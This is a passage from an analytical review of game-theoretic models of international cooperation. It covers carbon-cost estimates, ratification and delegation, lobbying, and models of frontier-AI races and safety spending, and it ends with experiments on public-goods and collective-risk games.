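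The share of the harm that falls at home hardly changes. The 2025 paper uses a world figure of $1,367 a tonne, so the United States bears about 17% of the harm from its own emissions, compared with about 15% under the conventional figures. Unilateral action becomes worthwhile because the total harm is much larger.

Hwang and Tol (2025), in *National social cost of carbon*, get very different numbers from a model that adds up effects on farming, health, energy use, sea level and other sectors in 198 countries. In their main case, the world cost is $8.4 a tonne. China bears $3.9 of this and the United States $1.2, while India gains slightly because extra carbon dioxide helps its crops. China's share is about 46%, but $3.9 a tonne would justify very few emission cuts. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and simpler versions of the model give world costs from $1.1 to $189.2 a tonne.

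Bilal and Känzig's figures also deserve caution, as they say themselves, because the uncertainty around the effects on each economy is wide. If the world cost were at the bottom of their interval and the American share stayed the same, the harm to the United States would be about $66 a tonne, less than the $80 they give as the average cost of cutting a tonne. They hold other countries' emissions constant, which rules out leakage. A leakage rate of 30% would reduce the $182 to about $127. They also treat the European Union as a single state, although its members have to agree among themselves. Schneider's June 2026 position paper, *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, treats the choice between the two methods as an open question.

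Even if Bilal and Känzig are right, most countries are too small for the argument to apply to them. A United States acting only in its own interest would still do much less than the world needs, because it would ignore more than four fifths of the harm from each tonne. But their estimates weaken the claim that only a treaty could give a major emitter a reason to act. If they are roughly correct, slow progress in a large economy needs another explanation, and domestic politics is an obvious candidate.

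### Legislatures that must ratify

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains with other governments but must also reach an agreement that the legislature at home will accept. A reluctant legislature can improve the terms or cause the agreement to fail, as a version of Harstad's model shows.

Suppose two states, each with *a* = 1 and *k* = 0, have decided to cut 4 in total and must divide it. If the negotiators did not need their legislatures' approval, they would settle on 2 each. Now suppose the first state's legislature has *k* = 1, so it finds cuts more expensive than its negotiator does and will reject any share above 1.83. The negotiators then settle on 1.83 for the first state and 2.17 for the second, and the legislature's reluctance saves its country some of the cost. If the legislature's *k*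 is 2, though, it will accept no more than 1.61. The second state would then have to cut 2.39, but it prefers no agreement to cutting more than 2.24, so the talks fail even though both negotiators wanted a deal.

This failure depends on the total being fixed. If the states could settle for a total of 3, they might still agree. Harstad notes that negotiators who are unsure what their legislatures will accept may seek smaller cuts from the start. Smaller cuts can attract more members, so a difficult legislature might even lead to a better treaty.

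### Voters who choose a reluctant negotiator

If a reluctant legislature helps in bargaining, voters might also want a reluctant leader. Strategic delegation means choosing a negotiator who cares less about the common problem than they do, in order to concede less. In Harstad's model, it cancels all the benefits of cooperation.

Suppose that *m* states have agreed to negotiate, and that voters in each state first elect a delegate. The delegate's cost parameter is *k*ᵈ, which can differ from the voters' own *k*. The delegates bargain honestly and choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so each state cuts:

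*x = ma − k*ᵈ

The typical voter takes the other states' cuts as given and would like her own state to cut only *a − k*. She can get this by electing a delegate for whom *ma − k*ᵈ equals *a − k*, which means:

*k*ᵈ *= (m − 1)a + k*

Putting this delegate's *k*ᵈ into the first equation gives *x = a − k*, which is what the state would have done without a treaty. In the ten-state example, voters with *k* = 0 elect delegates with *k*ᵈ = 9. The delegates cooperate fully, but each state cuts only 10 − 9 = 1, and everyone gets 9.5 instead of the 50 they would have got if all voters had elected people like themselves. Each voter has still chosen sensibly given what the others do.

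This result depends on several assumptions. Voters must know how candidates would negotiate and vote on that basis, but real elections usually depend on many other issues. A delegate's reluctance must have no effect on what other states do. The size of each state's cut must also be negotiable. If the only choice is whether all states make the same fixed cut, a voter who favours it has no reason to elect someone who opposes it. Timing also matters, because delegation can lead to a larger coalition if voters choose their delegates before states decide whether to join.

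Payments between states can bring the problem back even when the project is fixed. In the earlier filter example, a payment of 20 from the harmed states would have left everyone better off. But a delegate who seems to dislike the project can demand a larger payment for agreeing to it, so every state has reason to send such a delegate.

Harstad calculates the size of this effect when states learn the project's exact cost only after choosing their delegates. If the project would have a 75% chance of approval with honest delegates, its chance with strategic ones is 75% divided by the number of states, or 37.5% for two states and 7.5% for ten. Payments therefore look more useful for a smelter and its neighbour than for a worldwide agreement.

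### Lobbies on both sides

Interest groups may offer a government support if it follows the policy they want. Let *α*ₐ be the fraction of people who benefit from cuts and belong to a lobby, and let *α*ₖ be the same fraction for those who pay for them. With lobbying on both sides, Harstad's model gives:

*x = a(1 + α*ₐ*)/(1 + α*ₖ*) − k*

If both sides are equally well organised, the fractions cancel and the state does what it would have done without lobbying. But the few large companies that pay for cuts can usually organise more easily than the many people who benefit. If 10% of the beneficiaries and 80% of those who pay belong to lobbies, then with *a* = 1 and *k* = 0 the state cuts 1.1/1.8, or about 0.61, instead of 1.

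Harstad cites Meng and Rode, who found a similar imbalance in lobbying over the US Waxman–Markey climate bill. Firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain.

Lobbying does less damage in this example than free riding. Free riding leads the state to cut pollution by 1 unit instead of the 10 it would cut under cooperation. Lobbying lowers that to 0.5 at worst, when everyone who pays for the cuts belongs to a lobby and no one who benefits does. The 0.5 figure depends on the assumption that a government values a dollar of support from a lobby as much as a dollar of benefit to the public. A government that cared more about campaign money would cut less.

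Beneficiaries who live abroad could lobby too. Harstad discusses research suggesting that foreign groups can make a government take account of the harm it causes abroad. Such lobbying would give people some influence in a country where they have no vote. But the influence may be very unequal, because a powerful country can press a small neighbour to cut pollution while ignoring the neighbour's pressure. The powerful country then has less reason to sign a treaty that would require it to cut too.

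An organised industry also has a reason to keep the cost of cutting pollution high. If a smelting company develops cheaper filters, the government will probably require it to install more of them, so the company may decide not to develop them. If the government has committed to a strict limit in a treaty, the company can't escape the limit and has a strong reason to make it cheaper to meet.

The benefit of this commitment can hold a larger treaty together, much as a trade penalty would. In the ten-state example, a state gains 4 by leaving a group of five. If the investment that the treaty encourages is worth at least 4 to each member, all five will stay. The treaty must be hard to break, because an industry that expects to win an exemption later will keep waiting to invest.

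### Governments that may lose office

Elections can make governments shortsighted. Spending on clean air usually pays off later, while a party in power can use the same money now for projects it particularly likes. Suppose a party values a dollar of spending by a factor of 1 + *Δ* when it is in office and by 1 when it isn't, and that it has a probability *p* of being in office in any later period. It then gives future costs and benefits an extra discount of:

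*β = (1 + pΔ)/(1 + Δ)*

If *Δ* is 1 and *p* is one half, *β* is 0.75. With *k* = 0, the party now in power cuts only three quarters as much as it would like future governments to cut. The next government reasons in the same way, so no government makes the larger cuts. A ruler who is certain to stay in power has *p* = 1 and does not face this problem, so an autocracy has an advantage in this respect.

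But the same problem makes treaties more attractive to elected governments. A government that wants its successors to cut more can sign a treaty that penalises them if they don't. In Harstad's model, turnover can therefore lead to larger coalitions, particularly when the treaty applies mainly to future governments. If *β* is very low, however, a government may break the treaty because its successors will bear the consequences.

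Some governments may also prefer a treaty that their opponents would break. Suppose most voters want to keep a treaty that the green party would keep and the brown party would break. These voters then have a reason to re-elect the greens. That reason would disappear if the penalties were strong enough to make both parties comply, so a green government can gain from signing a weak treaty. A brown government can gain from signing an even weaker one that most voters would rather break. Either party gains only if the treaty matters enough to affect how people vote.

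### Majority rule among states

Treaties usually require the consent of every state they bind. Suppose ten states vote on a joint project, and each has a 75% chance of benefiting from it, independently of the others. Without payments between them, the chance that the project is approved is only about 6% if all ten must agree, but about 92% if six votes are enough.

Before they know which projects will come up, all ten states might therefore prefer majority rule, even though each will sometimes lose. Majority rule also changes which delegates voters choose. The winning majority can make the losers pay, so states risk having to pay if they are left out. A state with an enthusiastic delegate is more likely to be included in the majority because it needs less persuading. This reduces the advantage of a reluctant delegate and might undo some of the harm that delegation causes under unanimity.

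The proposal assumes that outvoted states will comply, but their compliance is much of what needs explaining when no authority can bind them. A state that loses an important vote can leave or refuse to comply. Harstad cites research in which this possibility limits how far states can move away from unanimity. Majority rule also doesn't help an upwind country and its one downwind neighbour, because a majority of two states is both of them.

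### Why a democracy's promises may be more credible

Checks and balances make a treaty harder to ratify, but they can also make it harder to break. Suppose a state has joined the ten-state treaty and cuts 10, and the president and the legislature must both agree to change this policy. The treaty then survives as long as one of them wants to keep it.

In the example above, with *δ* = 0.8, a decision-maker with *k* = 0 keeps the promise if there is at least a 25% chance that others will detect cheating. A president with *k* = 3 would break it even if detection were certain. If the president can act alone, other states will expect the president to break the promise and may refuse to cut in return. If a legislature with *k* = 0 must also agree to break it, the promise is credible whenever the chance of detection is at least 25%. Giving another body a veto can make the promise more credible but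 never less.

Delegation can help in the same way. Voters gain from a reluctant delegate when the states bargain, but once they have a treaty, they may gain from letting an agency that cares more about pollution than they do enforce it. Harstad compares this with the argument for an independent central bank, which can promise low inflation more credibly than an elected government.

But a policy that is hard to repeal is also hard to introduce. Suppose that a measure costs one party 0.2 a year and another party 0.8, and that its benefit in any year is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both must agree, a benefit just above 0.8 this year is not enough for the second party to accept the measure, because the first party could block repeal in later years when the benefit is lower. With *δ* = 0.9, the second party accepts only if the benefit is at least about 0.96. The further apart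 the parties are, the more often they will reject useful measures.

The argument about credibility also holds only if breaking a promise requires everyone's consent. If a president can withdraw from a treaty, or stop enforcing it, without asking the legislature, the legislature's support adds little credibility. Democracies sign more treaties than other states, possibly because their commitments are stronger. But they would also sign more if their governments used weak treaties to win elections, so the number of signatures isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

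## Models of competition over frontier AI

In the ten-state pollution example, a state pays the same to cut a unit of pollution whatever the other states do, but a country may lose more by slowing AI development if its rivals press on. A country that slows down loses some progress, and it may also lose a lasting military or economic advantage if the first country to build a very powerful system would gain one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into giving less weight to the future, ignoring the danger to others, and trying to beat rivals. The first two can also explain pollution, so the third is the main difference between the two problems.

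### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model, often the starting point for later work, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

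A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse/µ*. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, which gives an expected loss of *ε/n*. Teams cut safety until the gain equals the loss:

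*s = µ/(en)*

If *µ* is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. Suppose *µ* = 1. Two teams with *e* = 1 each choose a safety of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and *e* is 0.5, they choose complete safety.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. When everyone knows every team's capability and the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety just below *s − Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff would then be about *s − Δ*, the probability that its AI works, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever *s* is above *Δ/e*, so the leader must keep its safety at or below that level to stay ahead. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2, and there is an 80%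 chance of disaster.

The formulas give these average chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

A disaster in this model harms the team that causes it as much as any other team, so the danger doesn't depend on the harm falling abroad, as it does with acid rain. Teams that fear a disaster still take risks because they want to win. The race is always safer when there is less enmity between teams, and usually safer when there are fewer teams.

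These results depend on the assumption that precautions slow a team down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports this assumption, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is faster and easier to build without regard for safety.

### Laggards, safer technology and bargains

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety. Overall, risk is lower when all states know each other's capabilities than when each state knows only its own, unless small leads are highly decisive.

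A state that is somewhat behind can be especially dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that may deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close to the leader, the laggard will cut corners for a chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard deploys the risky technology only if it catches up.

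Stafford and his co-authors also find that making a technology safer can lead states to take more risks with it. Suppose a powerful system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a weaker one has a 5% chance, and both states use the weaker one. If researchers reduce the powerful system's risk to 12%, the states may switch to it and then face a greater risk than before.

Rivals might also negotiate an end to a race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

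### Two states that can race or hold back

A much simpler example has two states, A and B, that can each race or restrain themselves. A's payoff comes first:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

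Now suppose that racing by either state creates a risk of catastrophe, with an expected cost of 2 to each of them. Subtracting 2 from both payoffs whenever anyone races gives:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains itself, A now does best to restrain itself too, because restraint gives it 3 and racing gives it 2. Mutual restraint is therefore stable. But if B races, A faces the catastrophe anyway and gets 0 by racing instead of −1, so mutual racing is stable as well. The outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 2*p*, so restraint is better if *p* is more than one half.

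Any expected loss above 1 removes the temptation to race alone. If the catastrophe would strike only other countries, A and B would lose nothing from it and would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. If a second racer added more than 1 to each state's expected loss, restraint would be best whatever the other state did.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds similar possibilities in a more detailed model of two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states race when they are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, but both pause if catastrophe looks bad enough. Between these extremes, the states may face a problem of trust, or the leader may pause while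 the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

A pause is easier to sustain in this model if winning brings less of an advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and conclude that racing isn't in any country's interest. Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what governments believe. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

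### Rivals that can watch each other

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when two competing firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm can change its speed of development at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

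If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing (keeping to the speed of safety research) can both be stable. If the danger is high, racing is no longer stable but pacing is. Faster safety research and greater concern for the future both favour pacing.

For example, suppose two equally advanced firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced and 5% if both paced themselves. If the yearly risk of disaster from racing stayed constant, both firms would be better off pacing themselves when that risk was above about 5%. At 3%, both would prefer to race, even though a disaster might harm the public far more than the firms. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted wider losses. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States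 and China.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its latest systems for six months, it can build up a six-month lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but teams in their model choose a level of safety once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down for as long as their rival does, which requires knowing what the rival is doing. A treaty would probably be closer to this model.

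### What a country would pay for its own safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) calculates how much preventing an AI catastrophe would be worth to people alive today. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person.

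The best amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

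Jones also gives an approximate test for whether to spend anything. Let *ξ* be the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* the expected value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Spending is worthwhile if:

*ξ × T × W > 1*

In the baseline, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the chance of extinction were 0.1%, the product would be 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%.

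These figures weaken the free-riding argument because they put no value on future generations and don't rely on concern for foreigners. Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population, but the total harm is large enough to make even a small domestic share worth preventing, as with Bilal and Känzig's climate estimates. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes.

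The case is weaker if much of the risk comes from abroad. If spending could remove only 20% of the risk, perhaps because foreign developers caused the rest, the best share of GDP to spend in Jones's model would fall to 5.9%. The case is also weaker for small countries. If the baseline describes the United States, a country with an economy one fifth the size could buy about a fifth as much safety with the same share of its GDP. The test would give 0.6, so the smaller country would have no reason to spend anything alone.

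Jones also assumes that AI development will go ahead, so the calculation covers spending on safety but not slowing down. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. The calculation gives a government no reason to prevent harms, such as fraud, that mostly affect people in other countries.

### Optimism and capture

A government acts on the danger it perceives, so one optimistic government can be enough to start a race. In the two-state example, suppose A believes a catastrophe has an expected loss of 0.5, while B believes it is 2. A will race because racing alone still looks better to it than mutual restraint. B, expecting this, will race too.

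Regulatory capture, where an industry bends regulation towards its own interests, can have the same effect. If racing gained A's government an extra 2 in support from AI companies, its payoff from racing alone would rise from 2 to 4. That is more than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, but the public would still bear the danger. In describing their article *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold claim that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing the European Union's data protection law.

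### Moving away or dividing the market

Lancieri and colleagues treat regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and a company decides whether to comply with the rules or evade them. If the company evades the rules, the government can tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement. The company can also leave the market.

Suppose a company earns 30 a year in a country, and complying with a rule costs 10. If the expected penalty for evasion is 6, the company will evade the rule. If the government raises the expected penalty to 15, the company will comply. But if compliance cost 35 and the government could prevent evasion completely, the company would leave.

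Countries therefore face a trade-off. If each country makes its own rules and tolerates some evasion, companies can engage in regulatory arbitrage. If countries insist on their own rules regardless of the consequences, the world market may split into separate markets. Companies then have to build different products for different countries and lose the savings of serving everyone with one system.

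Common rules or a "Brussels effect" would reduce both problems. In a Brussels effect, companies adopt one large market's strict rules everywhere because separate versions cost too much. For example, Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the European Union required them. In 2025 Lancieri and colleagues considered both outcomes unlikely for AI in the short to medium term. They expected countries to insist on their own rules on the issues that mattered most to them and to cooperate selectively on others. They also warned that companies might push countries towards common rules that were too weak.

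*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) considers taxing the electricity or water that data centres use. Such a tax could encourage efficiency and pay for improvements to the electricity grid, but companies might move their computing to countries with lower taxes.

If a data centre moves to another country, its demands on water and electricity move with it, as the smelter's local smoke does. But a dangerous AI system might do just as much harm from another country, as carbon dioxide does. A country can also keep an unsafe AI product out of its market and still suffer from a catastrophe that the product causes elsewhere.

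### Whether rules forfeit the race

Many politicians and AI companies argue that safety rules would let a rival country win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes its three main assumptions. The first is that a lead will last, but Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that rules significantly slow innovation, but Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. The third is that racing makes a country more secure. Abiri instead expects deregulation to make disinformation and biological weapons harder to control, and eventually to leave states with AI they cannot control at all.

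The shrinking gap also supports the case for racing, because a country whose rival is only months behind could lose its lead if it delays by a few months. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is greatest when rivals are almost level. They quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a one-sided pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Abiri can reply that everyone loses when every country deregulates, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each state still does better by racing.

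Abiri's argument about how regulation affects competitiveness is more persuasive. A rule that hardly slows development can be worth having even if the rival has no such rule. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA could make it harder to build a biological weapon without stopping any company from training a larger AI system. Abiri cites a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness, but that evidence may not apply to a rule that delays each new AI system by six months. So the case for regulating alone is strongest for rules that protect people at home and hardly slow development, and weakest for a general slowdown.

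### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, consider AI safety as a public good like a stable climate. Companies and countries may free ride on each other's safety measures. A published method for testing dangerous systems is clearly a public good, since any developer can use it. But some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a country that shares it may help a rival.

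Warming depends on total emissions, so even a small country's cuts help a little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the danger of catastrophe depends only on the more advanced firm. A laggard that pauses while the leader races does not reduce the danger. If the leader pauses, the danger stops growing only until the laggard overtakes the leader. Prevention therefore depends on restraint by the developers who could take the lead, and one careless developer among them could put everyone at risk.

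Blomquist and colleagues also discuss "privileged groups", whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. A great power might enforce safety standards in its own interest, and other countries would benefit. Jones's figures suggest that the United States could be in this position. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately could intensify the race. They add that calling safety everyone's responsibility must not make the leading developers less accountable, and that safety requirements should not unduly restrict poorer countries' use of AI.

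### Few developers and few chip suppliers

Only a few countries host frontier AI development, which helps cooperation because each developer has fewer rivals to watch, but doesn't guarantee it. Two states could sustain full cooperation in the pollution model, but that model had no reward for coming first, and even two states can fail to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Having few developers can also help companies profit at the public's expense. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

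Few companies make the most advanced AI chips. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* points out that chips, unlike software, are physical objects that officials can inspect. A government with power over the suppliers could refuse chips to a developer that moved abroad to avoid its rules, which would reduce leakage. Two rivals could also use data centre inspections to check that neither was secretly training a much larger system, which might partly make up for the lack of an authority above states.

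The most prominent use of this power, however, has been the United States' restriction of China's access to advanced chips. Such restrictions may slow a rival down, but they could also increase the enmity that makes races dangerous and encourage the rival to make its own chips.

Just Security argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. Jones's calculation suggests that this view is too pessimistic about catastrophes that would also strike the leading countries. It is more plausible for harms that fall elsewhere, such as crimes committed in other countries with American or Chinese systems.

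## Experiments and surveys on whether people will accept restraint

Models of pollution and AI races usually assume that each country cares only about its own costs and benefits. Condition 6 assumes much the same about governments and the voters or organised interests they follow. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by paying people to play games in which restraint costs money, and by surveying people about climate policy. The games use small amounts of real money. The surveys ask about real problems, but respondents pay nothing when they say yes.

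### Restraint for people who have no vote

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) designed a game in which restraint helps only people who play later. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. After each group there is an 80% chance that another will follow. The later players, like the owner of the orchard downwind of a foreign smelter, have no vote on the decision and can't do anything in return.

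When each person decided alone, 68% took no more than a fair share of 10 units, but most pools still ran out almost immediately. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only four had a full pool to pass on, and no pool lasted until the fourth group. If four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. If everyone takes either 10 or 20 units, and 68% of people take 10, the chance that all five people in a group take 10 is only about 15%.

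Hauser and colleagues also ran a version with a vote. Each of the five people proposed an amount, and all of them then took the median, or middle, proposal. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. Selfish players would have voted to take 20 each, since they gained nothing from a full pool after their own turn. So the vote worked only because most people were willing to give something up for strangers.

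A vote lets three moderate people overrule two greedy ones. If 68% of people are moderate, voting raises a group's chance of sparing the pool from about 15% to about 81%. The share of moderate people also rose to 88%, perhaps because people no longer feared that others would make their restraint pointless. At that share, the chance would be almost 99%. Voting still worked fairly well when restraint required people to give up more. Each time Hauser and colleagues lowered the safe limit by 10 units, a pool's chance of surviving fell by about 15 percentage points.

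### Votes that leave some people free

In another version of the game, three of the five people voted and had to follow the result. The other two took whatever they liked, without knowing what the voters had decided. Hauser and colleagues then simulated thousands of longer games using the choices real players had made. Only 1.5% of pools lasted through 15 groups, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone.

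These figures imply that a pool had about a 76% chance of surviving each group under the partial vote and a 99% chance under the full vote. The partial vote was therefore much better than no vote, but a pool that cannot recover has to survive every group. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that bound only some countries. The comparison probably fits irreversible harms best, because a rule that works about three times in four may be well worth having if the harm fades once the activity stops.

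Players may also refuse to let a vote bind them. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon gave each member of a nine-person group 100 tokens a round. Each token put into a common fund returned 0.15 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.85 tokens while the group gained 0.35 overall. When members decided individually and could not talk to one another, contributions fell to about 1%. When they elected one member to decide for all nine, average contributions stayed above 85%.

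Hamman and colleagues then let members opt out of the elected member's decisions, much as a state can stay out of a treaty. Contributions dropped to 11.4%. Letting members talk before they chose raised the figure to 60%, although only half of the groups kept contributions high. Talking may help states too, but nine people in a chat room can probably agree much more easily than governments can.

An experiment described by the Swiss Network for International Studies (SNIS) compared how one worldwide electorate and several local ones voted on a global public good. Support moved towards the best level of the good when everyone voted together, but people voting in separate jurisdictions supported far too little of it. They did so even when their own jurisdiction would have gained by paying for the good alone, because the other jurisdictions would have benefited without paying.

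In the earlier filter example, where half of the harm falls at home, a public that cared only about its own gains would pay 40 to save 50. A public that also cared about fairness might refuse, because it would gain only 10 while its neighbour gained 50 for nothing. Bilal and Känzig argue that the United States and the European Union would benefit from cutting most of their emissions alone. Even if they are right, voters may object to other countries' free riding.

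### Harming bystanders

The game in *Give Everybody a Voice!* (Engel and Rockenbach, 2014) is closer to the case of the smelter and the orchard. Four active players can each pay 0, 10 or 20 tokens into a fund, while three bystanders can only watch. Each token paid in gives every active player 0.4 tokens, so the four together gain 0.6 after the cost. In one version, each token also takes 0.2 from every bystander, so the three together lose the same 0.6 that the active players gain.

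For the first ten rounds, the active players paid in about as much when they knew they were harming bystanders as when they weren't harming them, with no significant difference between the two. Condition 6 predicts this behaviour.

All seven players then took a non-binding vote on how much the active players should pay in over the next ten rounds. Contributions still fell by an average of 2.7 tokens in the version that harmed bystanders, while they rose by 3.1 in a version where bystanders lost nothing. A vote can apparently protect outsiders even if nobody enforces it, which supports some of the weaker forms of influence that Fung and Gray discuss.

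But the players voted before they knew whether they would be active players or bystanders in the next ten rounds, whereas voters in the smelter's country know which side of the border they live on. People who had been bystanders in the first ten rounds were also much more likely to recommend paying in nothing. The recommendation was easy to follow, too. Each token paid in cost the payer 0.6 after the return, so a selfish player would have paid nothing anyway, while a smelter has to spend money to fit filters.

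The vote did not secure high contributions when they helped the bystanders. Six of the nine groups recommended contributing all 20 tokens, but the active players often gave much less. They tended to give less after rounds in which the bystanders had out-earned them. As in the experiment with local electorates, people disliked making a sacrifice while others benefited for free.

### Reaching a target to avoid disaster

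A country's restraint can also protect its own people. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, studied this with groups of six. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats the experiment, describes the rules. Each player starts with €40 and pays €0, €2 or €4 into a fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything, depending on the version.

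The target requires an average of €20 from each player. A player who pays €20 keeps the other €20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody pays anything, each player averages €4 when the risk of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%. Paying is therefore clearly worthwhile for the group only at the highest risk. Even then, only about half of the groups reached the target. Players who contribute are protecting their own money, so the groups' failures have more to do with trust than with indifference to other people.

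In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that groups almost always avoided a disaster if they knew exactly how much they had to contribute. Cooperation collapsed when groups were uncertain where the danger began, but uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference.

For example, suppose ten countries face a disaster that would cost each of them 60, and each unit of pollution a country cuts costs it 1. If everyone knows that preventing the disaster takes 100 units of cuts and nine countries have cut 10 each, the tenth would save at most 10 by cutting less and would lose 60. Now suppose the amount needed could be anything from 50 to 150 units, with every amount equally likely. By cutting one unit less, a country saves 1 and raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which has an expected cost to it of only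 0.6. It will therefore cut less, although the expected cost to the ten countries together is 6.

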